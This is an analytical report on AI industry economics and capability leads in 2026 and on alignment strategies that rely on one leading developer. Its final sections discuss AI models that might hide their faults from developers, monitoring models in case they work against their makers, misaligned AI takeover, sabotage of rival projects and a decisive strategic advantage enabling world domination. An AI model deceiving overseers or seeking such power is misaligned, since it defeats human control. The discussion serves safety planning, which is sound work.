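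The adjusted figures leave out some real costs. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), OpenAI's exclude $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Including it would bring the company's third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion. Anthropic's exclude stock-based pay and $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, with those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter.

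Both companies have also reported much larger net losses, which are a poor measure of their running costs. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Delo.ua's *Творець ChatGPT вийде на біржу зі збитком у 39 мільярдів доларів* similarly links OpenAI's 2025 net loss of about $39 billion to a revaluation.

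Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud partners make for it as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) notes. Anthropic is ahead either way. Nearly half of its revenue, at most $8.5 billion in the third quarter, comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies would have to keep more than 80% of that money for Anthropic's revenue to drop to OpenAI's $10 billion.

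OpenAI's figures are generally less certain. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

**Gross margin.** In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48% of its revenue. At the end of 2025, its computing costs were still higher than its revenue. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a margin of 85%, which must leave out a large part of the computing bill, probably the part for research and training. If 85% is the margin over the cost of serving customers, and it applied throughout the first half of 2026, serving them cost about $2.4 billion. The other $6.5 billion of computing and infrastructure spending would have gone mostly to research, training and free use.

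An 85% margin would be strong evidence that Anthropic's models are not a commodity, since customers would be paying nearly seven times what the models cost to run. Anthropic's overall profit is thin because of its fixed costs, not because rivals have forced its prices down to running costs.

The same assumption gives a rough idea of how many developers the market could support. Anthropic's adjusted costs were about $14.4 billion in the third quarter. Serving customers would account for $2.5 billion of that, leaving $11.9 billion in fixed costs. Anthropic and OpenAI together had $27 billion in revenue, which would cover the fixed costs of 1.9 developers like Anthropic at an 85% margin, or 1.1 at a 50% margin.

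This leaves out what Google and other developers earn, so the whole market could support more. It also counts spending on future models against today's sales. The two companies' combined revenue grew 48% in one quarter, and they are spending for the much larger market they expect.

Price cuts have had only a modest effect on Anthropic's revenue so far. Lower-priced new versions and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, compared with total growth of $5.4 billion. But the cheaper Opus 5.5 came out only nine days before the third quarter ended, so its effect will appear mainly in the fourth quarter.

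Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Applied to revenue for the first nine months, that share comes to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This gives a rough idea of how much a developer could lose by enforcing its rules sooner.

### Raising the money

Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised $93.5 billion, more than the record $85.7 billion that SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, raised in its June listing. The shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares (Anthropic, 2026), so the company received about $91.6 billion before fees.

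Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, before its listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Customers had paid for much of the cost of reaching the frontier, so Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of outside funding. A new developer would have to raise far more than that today to match Anthropic's computing contracts, and would start without those customers.

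### Who has entered and who has left

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 in January 2025 to 85 in December, while the number of distinct models rose from 253 to 651. Most of the new developers published their weights, and the number of closed developers held steady. In March 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* collected prices for only 318 models on the platform. The two studies may count models differently, but the lower count suggests that many models had already gone out of service.

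Moonshot, with Kimi K3, was the main newcomer near the frontier in 2026. According to Taboga, Moonshot planned to list in Hong Kong soon after K3's release at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly a fiftieth of Anthropic's. A company that small can train a near-frontier model, even if it can't serve everyone who wants to use it.

Other recent entrants can fund their models with money from other businesses. Amazon, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent all have large businesses that can pay for model development, and SpaceX backs SpaceXAI. Thinking Machines is an exception because it has no parent company.

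Developers that give up often sell their staff and technology rather than go bankrupt. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection, which had built its own large models, along with most of its employees. Amazon hired Adept's leaders that June, and Google hired Character.AI's in August. All three companies survived but stopped competing to build the most capable models, so counting the developers still in business understates how many have dropped out.

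### Chips, clouds and ownership

The market for chips is much more concentrated than the market for models. One supplier has 86% of the accelerator market, which alone adds about 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and makes that market as concentrated as one with fewer than 1.4 equal-sized firms. Chip designers also depend heavily on TSMC, so a new designer gives developers another choice but doesn't add manufacturing capacity.

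The largest developers have some choice of chips. Anthropic uses systems from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. A developer may also depend on a rival for computing capacity. Anthropic rents some from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude.

Cloud companies own parts of the developers they supply. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest a combined $26 billion in Anthropic's listing. Microsoft and Amazon have also invested in OpenAI.

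These stakes give the cloud companies less control than their size suggests. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes through a special share, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board.

Owning part of a rival can weaken competition. If Google owns about 7% of Anthropic ($100 billion of $1.4 trillion), it bears about 7 cents of every dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Claude, which alone is a small deterrent. Google's cloud contract with Anthropic probably matters more, because Google earns more as a supplier when Claude grows. But it also gives Google a reason to keep a strong rival to Gemini in business.

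### How a supplier could disadvantage its customers

Developers sell models to companies whose applications compete with their own. Foreclosure happens when a supplier weakens its rivals by using its control of something they need. A developer could do this without cutting rivals off, by giving their applications slower responses, shorter context or later access to new features.

Suppose a developer earns $20 a month from each user of its own coding app and $8 from each user of a rival app that runs on its model. It slows the rival's service, and 100 users leave. If 60 of them move to the developer's app, it gains $1,200 a month and loses $800. If only 30 do, because the others choose an app built on another company's model, it gains $600 and loses $800. In this example, this kind of foreclosure is profitable only if more than 40% of the departing users switch to the developer's own app.

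Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this reasoning into a formal model with one supplier, which gives rivals worse service than its own app if:

α*m*·*s*ᵤ[(1 − *s*ᵤ) + *s*] > *pρη* / *q*

The left side is the gain from drawing users to the supplier's app. It depends on how much an app's quality relies on the AI model (α), the supplier's profit margin on its own app (*m*), and the market shares of that app (*s*ᵤ) and of each rival (*s*). The right side is the API revenue the supplier would lose. It depends on the access price (*p*), the probability that a rival enters the market (*ρ*), how strongly that probability responds to service quality (*η*), and the quality that rivals receive (*q*).

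Other things equal, a supplier has more reason to foreclose rivals when its own app is very profitable, and less when API access is expensive or rivals can easily switch suppliers. Besanson acknowledges that routing gateways make switching easier. An economic model with only one supplier therefore probably overstates the danger to applications that can switch between AI models, but it fits those built closely around one AI model's features.

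Besanson uses the model to compare companies as of April 2026. He finds Google and OpenAI in the best position to gain from foreclosure. He sees little risk of foreclosure by Anthropic in consumer markets but more in coding, where Claude Code competes with products built on Claude. Some of the inputs are his own judgements, so the comparison can help decide where to look but isn't evidence of misconduct. Anthropic would also have a lot to lose from foreclosure, since its five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue, or roughly $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

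Restricting access to a developer's best model can have a similar effect. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but limited the more capable Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. A developer may have good safety reasons for this, but partners with access still gain an advantage over competitors without it. Besanson proposes requiring developers to disclose such tiers and how customers qualify for them.

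### What competition authorities have found

In 2024 and 2025, competition authorities warned about these arrangements more than they intervened. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies gained shares of revenue and some consultation rights, while the developers agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. They did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

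Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in April 2024 finding more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. But it later decided that it couldn't review Amazon's or Google's partnerships with Anthropic, or Microsoft's with OpenAI, under UK merger law. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, however, and cleared it. The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules didn't apply.

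Merger law fits this problem poorly because a cloud company can use a computing contract to influence a developer without controlling it. These reviews also predate most of Anthropic's current commitments.

### The case for concentration and the case for entry

Korinek and Vipra argue that scale favours large developers. This would explain why the number of closed developers stopped growing in 2025 while open-weight developers multiplied. It also fits the discount for long computing contracts, the departures of Inflection and Adept, and Menlo's finding that the three largest developers had a growing share of business API use.

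Their argument explains less well which company leads. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, so it could spread its costs over far more sales. A year later, Anthropic had about 70% more revenue than OpenAI and lower costs. Scale may limit how many developers can afford to compete at the frontier, but it may not protect the developer that is currently largest.

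The argument that new developers can enter the market starts from how quickly others catch up with the leaders, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Such rapid catching up would explain why developers cut the prices of their cheaper models so sharply in 2026, but not how an independent newcomer could afford to stay near the frontier as computing commitments grow.

Developers can enter the market much more easily just behind the frontier than at it. They can train a good model for a small fraction of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend, and competition from such models is enough to hold down prices for routine work. Companies that want to lead need either another profitable business or investors willing to fund years of spending. OpenAI still spends more than $2 for every dollar it earns. If investors stopped covering the difference, the frontier could lose one of its largest developers while dozens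 of companies continued to sell cheaper models.

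## How far the leading developer is ahead

The developer with the best model doesn't always earn the most money. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about 70% more revenue than OpenAI, but OpenAI's models had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index in November 2025, but Menlo Ventures' survey that month put Google third in business spending on model APIs. In April 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 quickly placed near the top of several major tests. About a week later, news came out that the company had missed its own revenue and user targets, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026).

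Chinese developers are further behind in sales than in capability. Their best models trail by months, but in October 2026 the six leading Chinese developers earned about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

A capability lead is the time a rival needs to match what the leading developer can do today. Alignment strategies depend mostly on this lead. A developer that pauses for three months to test a dangerous model stays ahead only if no rival can catch up in that time, even if the developer has a large share of sales. Sales matter less directly. They help pay for the next model and determine how many people rely on a developer's safeguards.

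### Scores, delays and unreleased models

The simplest measure of a lead is the difference between two developers' benchmark scores. Points are hard to interpret on their own, but dividing the gap by the long-run rate at which top scores rise converts it into time. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals a lead of nearly seven months (8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9).

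The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) builds a similar scale by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) models the chance that a model solves a task as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

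This method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything, which is only roughly true. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one set of competition maths problems (97% against 92%), but lower on a set of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%).

Scores also depend on who chooses the tests, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the US frontier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. V4 Pro did much worse on some tests that DeepSeek left out of its report, including a private one in which models rewrite software in another programming language. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't choose them after seeing where V4 Pro did badly.

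A lead is easier to interpret in months than in index points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the Artificial Analysis index score of GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. That gap can't be measured in months until an open-weight model scores 60.

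The delay also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with earlier closed leaders on each day from January to late May 2026. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. On that lenient test, open-weight models were four months behind on average. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher actual score raised the delay to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the trend rate.

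Neither measure captures models that a developer has built but not released. If developers hold models back for different lengths of time, then:

actual lead = public delay + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

Suppose a rival's public models trail the leader's by two months. If the leader uses new models internally for four months before release and the rival for one, the leader is actually five months ahead (2 + 4 − 1).

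Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much a public ranking can miss by leaving out unreleased models. Anthropic's partners were using it to find and fix software flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 57% on a benchmark for building working exploits from known flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model in late May. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of hacking challenges. Outsiders could make this comparison only because Anthropic had announced the model and CAISI had access to it.

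### How long leaders stay in front

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led the Artificial Analysis index for roughly a year. Demirer and colleagues found that the leader changed more often after that, and that most new leaders improved on the previous one by smaller margins. On the ECI, GPT-4 stayed first for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, 17 models had taken first place by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

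Developers have stayed in first place longer than individual models have, because the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same developer. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held first place for about seven months, from mid-April to mid-November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

Some changes in which model ranks first are too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points, more than any earlier model. By early July, Epoch AI had recalculated the scores and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 155.1, slightly less than the earlier GPT-5.3 Codex, so on the new figures Gemini had never led. In the July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

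The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 produced the sharpest disagreement about the size of the lead. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Taboga judges it comparable to Opus 4.8, which was then seven weeks old. K3 also beat both leaders in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, and the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) drew the obvious conclusion. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

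That conclusion was probably too strong. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. He argued that its benchmark scores overstated its abilities, partly because they came from its maximum-effort setting, which uses far more tokens than its rivals typically do.

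### The gaps in months

The gap between the top two developers is small. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At the usual pace of progress, a two-point gain takes less than two months. Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering, so which model is ahead depends on the task. In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

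The gaps between closed and open-weight models, and between American and Chinese ones, are larger. Epoch AI finds that every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months. UK AISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give separate estimates of the gap in hacking skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the UK AISI estimates in August.

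| Gap | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First and second developer** | September 2026 | under 2 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| **Closed and open-weight, overall** | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| **Closed and open-weight, hacking** | August 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI, in Semafor |
| **Closed and open-weight, hacking** | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
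| **US and Chinese, overall** | Average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| **US and Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro** | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| **US and Chinese, GLM-5.2** | June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |

The GLM-5.2 figure is the time since OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the model that CAISI found most similar overall. GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's figures are probably the better guide to general ability because some of its tests are private. Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

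Open-weight models and Chinese models now trail the leading models by nearly the same amount, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. In the July ECI scores, the best closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was only half a point above the open-weight GLM-5.2.

It's unclear whether these gaps are growing. Epoch AI's average gap for open-weight models rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. But UK AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as the United States restricts chip exports and developers crack down on distillation.

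### Whether automated research could widen the lead

The leading developer could get further ahead by using its best model for AI research. The model can run experiments and write training code, which helps the developer build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the research again. If the developer keeps its best models in-house, rivals have to do their research with weaker ones.

Models can already do long stretches of coding on their own. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, models work for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026. Rebuilding a program is a narrower job than research, because the program already exists.

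The leader would also pay less for this help. If a developer's 500 researchers each used $2,000 of AI a day at list prices for 250 days a year, the total would be $250 million. A developer with its own frontier model pays only what the model costs to run, while a rival without a comparable model would have to buy access.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and automation lets it advance 1.5 times as fast as its rival. In the next year it makes 18 months of progress, measured at the rival's pace, while the rival makes 12. In general:

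lead after *t* months = starting lead + (*r* − 1)*t*

*r* is the leader's speed relative to the rival's. If the leader starts three months ahead and *r* is 1.5, its lead after a year is 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 months, so the rival would need nine more months to reach the leader's year-end position.

A benchmark comparison would understate that change. At the end of the year, the rival's model would match what the leader had six months earlier, so the comparison would show a six-month gap. But the rival would need nine months to reach the leader's current level, because the leader makes in six months the progress that takes the rival nine.

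The example assumes that the rival never gets the same boost. Suppose instead that any developer speeds up by half once it reaches the leader's starting level. The rival gets there after three months. By then the leader is ahead by what used to be 4.5 months of progress. The rival now covers that distance in three months, so it is still three months behind, even though the capability gap has grown. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about K3, saying that the months are "denser" than they used to be.

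Limited computing power restricts how much AI agents can speed up research, because they can propose experiments much faster than a developer's chips can run them. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments and agents double the speed of everything else, the project takes 75% as long as before, so research speeds up by only a third. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the project's speed in that case. The share of research tasks that agents can complete therefore doesn't measure how much faster research becomes, and people still have to check the work and do the tasks that agents fail. Limited computing power could also concentrate the market, because a leader with more chips can run more experiments and more agents than its rivals.

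So far the public scores show no clear acceleration. The first reasoning model on the ECI, o1-mini, scored about 137 in September 2024. Growth of 14 points a year would give about 165 two years later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The scores can't establish whether progress is accelerating, because they leave out unreleased models and a point near the top of the scale may be harder to gain than one lower down.

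Rivals don't have to repeat all of the leader's research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from April 2026, describes how ideas spread when researchers talk to each other or change jobs, and when other developers reconstruct a method from public information. Knowing that something is possible can also persuade rivals to work on it. Since research is the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, followers that can copy the results avoid a very large cost. This would help explain why no model since GPT-4 has matched its year in the lead. Copying might become less effective if AI agents made discoveries inside one company faster than people could spread them to others.

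Copying also makes it hard to predict what would happen if the leader slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they gain through distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources. Suppose a follower is six months behind, keeps pace with the leader, and gets half of its progress by copying. If the leader paused and the copying continued, the follower would catch up in six months. If the leader also stopped the copying, the follower would need a year.

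## Alignment strategies that rely on one leading developer

Several plans for making advanced AI safe assume that one developer will be ahead of the rest. Most concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far outperform people. Such systems could pursue goals nobody intended, and people could permanently lose control of them. A developer with a lead can act with some caution without being overtaken immediately.

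| Strategy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| **Spend a lead on safety work** | A capability lead at least as long as the planned delay |
| **Set norms from the frontier** | Enough revenue or investment to keep up, and rivals that follow the example |
| **Help a safer rival finish first** | One developer recognisably close to AGI, and others willing to stop competing |
| **Run a single national or international project** | A political decision to merge or replace existing developers |
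| **Gain a decisive strategic advantage** | A lead longer than the final burst of progress |

None of these strategies strictly requires a large share of today's sales. Setting norms comes closest to needing market dominance, because revenue from customers funds the next frontier model and a developer with many customers has more influence. A single project would become dominant through a political decision, so current market shares are poor evidence about whether it would work.

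### Spending the lead

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the main options into lettered plans in 2025. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, uses a version of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, defines the plans in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan D, developers race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States keeps racing China but "burns the lead", slowing down as much as it can without falling behind. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to make the lead last longer. Plan A replaces the race with a verified agreement between the two countries, and Plan S shuts development down.

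Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have drafted a roadmap for a company carrying out Plan C, which *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume that the company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders would accept very costly measures, such as slowing down for several months. The company would then go through four steps:

1. It keeps making its models more capable and uses them for safety research, under close monitoring in case they are working against it.
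2. It stops once the models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, assuming it could trust them.
3. It spends most of its lead trying to make the models trustworthy and testing whether they are.
4. It hands the research and the strategic decisions to the models, keeping part of the lead so that they don't have to rush either.

The company pauses late because more capable models can do more safety research in each month of delay, but it accepts a greater risk of losing control of the models before the pause.

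Rivals would still be catching up after the handover. The roadmap lists four ways to deal with them: give them the alignment method, stay ahead of them, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. The first works only if the method takes little extra time or resources, because a developer in a hurry won't adopt it otherwise.

### How much delay a lead can buy

If the leader stops completely and its rivals keep going, then:

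longest pause = lead − reserve for the handover

The same limit applies if the leading developer slows down instead of stopping. A developer six months ahead could work at half its rivals' speed for a year before they caught up. But it would make six months of progress in that year, so the total delay would still be only six months.

Kokotajlo thinks that three months is far too little time to solve alignment and that the work will probably take more than a year. A capable model might hide its faults until it is too late to correct them, so developers can't rely on quick trial and error. They may also have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence. The table compares, in months, a 12-month minimum with the 2026 lead estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI. The one-month reserve is an assumption.

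| Who could catch up | Lead | Longest pause | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The second developer** | under 2 | under 1 | over 11 |
| **The best open-weight models** | 4–6 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| **Leading Chinese developers** | 6–8 | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| **Anyone, at Plan C's longest assumed lead** | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Greenblatt and Larsen recommend Plan C for a company that can't get more time, but they don't claim that the lead is long enough, and they call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan. *What's the short timeline plan?* covers what a developer could do under an even tighter constraint, where it refuses to delay by more than three months. Three months is still longer than the gap between the top two developers.

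AI systems could speed up alignment research, but probably not enough to finish it within a developer's lead. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade without AI help. Even if they could, and AI systems did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would take people 12 months. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the bottleneck, since people would have to check the research before relying on it. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could finish in a few years, which is still longer than any lead in the table.

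Regulation could provide more time than one company's restraint. If the US government slowed all American developers together, the time available would depend on their lead over China, not on the gap between the top two. If copying American work accounts for half of Chinese developers' progress, stopping them from copying during the pause could extend that lead from about seven months to 14. This is one reason Kokotajlo now favours regulating at home first and then inviting China to match it. But 14 months barely exceeds his minimum, and reaching it would require a national policy and much better security as well as a lead.

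Unreleased models could also make the leader's true lead longer than the public one.

A pause would be expensive too, because the developer would still pay for the computing capacity it had reserved. It could keep selling its existing models, but rivals would soon match them and push down their price. Commoditization therefore makes a pause more expensive even if the leader's technical advantage stays the same.

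### Setting norms from the frontier

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's founders expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well. Anthropic justifies building such AI anyway by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It calls this a "calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes and disputes.

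There is also a technical argument. *The Checklist*, by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, warns that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, which it could lose if it ran short of computing power or botched a training run. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise reports that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

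So far the market has supported a developer with this strategy. Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI without having needed a monopoly, and the two companies' best models are close in capability. A developer in second or third place can still study frontier models and advise governments. Anthropic's stated safety goals include a path for policymakers to manage AI risks across the industry.

Sales don't show whether rivals will copy a safety-minded developer's safety practices. If customers chose Claude for its safeguards, competitors would have a commercial reason to adopt similar ones. But most of Menlo's respondents chose models for performance, which gives competitors more reason to copy Claude's coding ability than its safeguards.

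A leading developer can slow the industry by holding back a product only if no other developer is ready to release something similar. In a discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a commenter credits the company with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, although an earlier release would probably have brought it investment and attention. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway.

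The strategy also has no natural stopping point, because each new frontier model gives rivals a reason to move faster, and their progress gives the leader a reason to train the next one. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that some people in AI want status and have talked themselves into believing that they must reach superintelligence first because they would be the safest, though it offers no data on how common this is. It suggests testing people's motives by asking whether they would support an international effort to stop the race. Someone who is racing only because others are should have little reason to refuse.

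### Stepping aside for a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome.

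This plan would concentrate the market through voluntary agreement. It works best when one project is so far ahead that the others have little to gain by continuing, and no developer appears close to having such a lead in 2026. Suppose the leading developer has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years, with the same chance of success in every month. An otherwise identical rival that is two months behind has a 52% chance. Both meet the trigger, so each could expect the other to step aside.

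Someone would also have to judge which project was safe enough to deserve help, and developers that believe in their own methods are unlikely to agree on which one. A deal to stop competing might break antitrust law, and OpenAI's investors would probably object.

Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, no longer include the promise. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. The new principles emphasize economic benefits more than the Charter does, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*.

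Greenblatt and Larsen discuss a similar move, which they call "self immolation". The leading company would stop improving its models, let a rival overtake it, and give that rival its safety research. They think this could look obviously right in hindsight, but that the people running the company would almost certainly reject it. The rival might also fail to use the research properly.

### Merging developers by political decision

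A government could create a single leader by merging its country's developers or starting its own project. That would end the domestic race, and the project would have only one set of models to protect from theft. The effect on the pace of research is harder to predict, since pooling the developers' chips could speed it up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down.

The research group Forethought weighs these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It finds the overall balance very unclear, but tentatively guesses that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommends working to improve whichever arrangement emerges rather than pushing for a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is an example of such work. It recommends, among other things, research agendas for using automated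 systems to improve safety as well as capabilities.

Evidence about capability still matters here, even though market shares don't. If every Western developer merged into one project, Chinese models would still be six to eight months behind, so the project could pause for about as long as a coordinated American industry could. The project also couldn't recall weights that developers had already published.

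An international project would escape that limit if every country with a frontier developer joined and none cheated. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable, and drafts a treaty in plain English to show how it could work. The author considers the treaty's details almost certainly wrong, and Forethought describes the series containing the note, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

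Governments could also slow the race without choosing a winner. Under Plan A, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models, but in monitored data centres and under a capability limit that the United States and China would raise together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until developers can proceed safely. Both proposals depend on governments controlling chips, which come from a handful of companies.

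Many readers of Plan A think neither government would agree to it, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

### A decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a technological lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. A well-meaning leader could use it to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Bostrom thinks that whether one project gains such a lead depends heavily on the speed of the final advance to superintelligence. One project will probably finish before another begins if the advance takes days or weeks, but several are likely to go through it at the same time if it takes years.

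The comparison is again between two lengths of time:

lead > duration of the final advance

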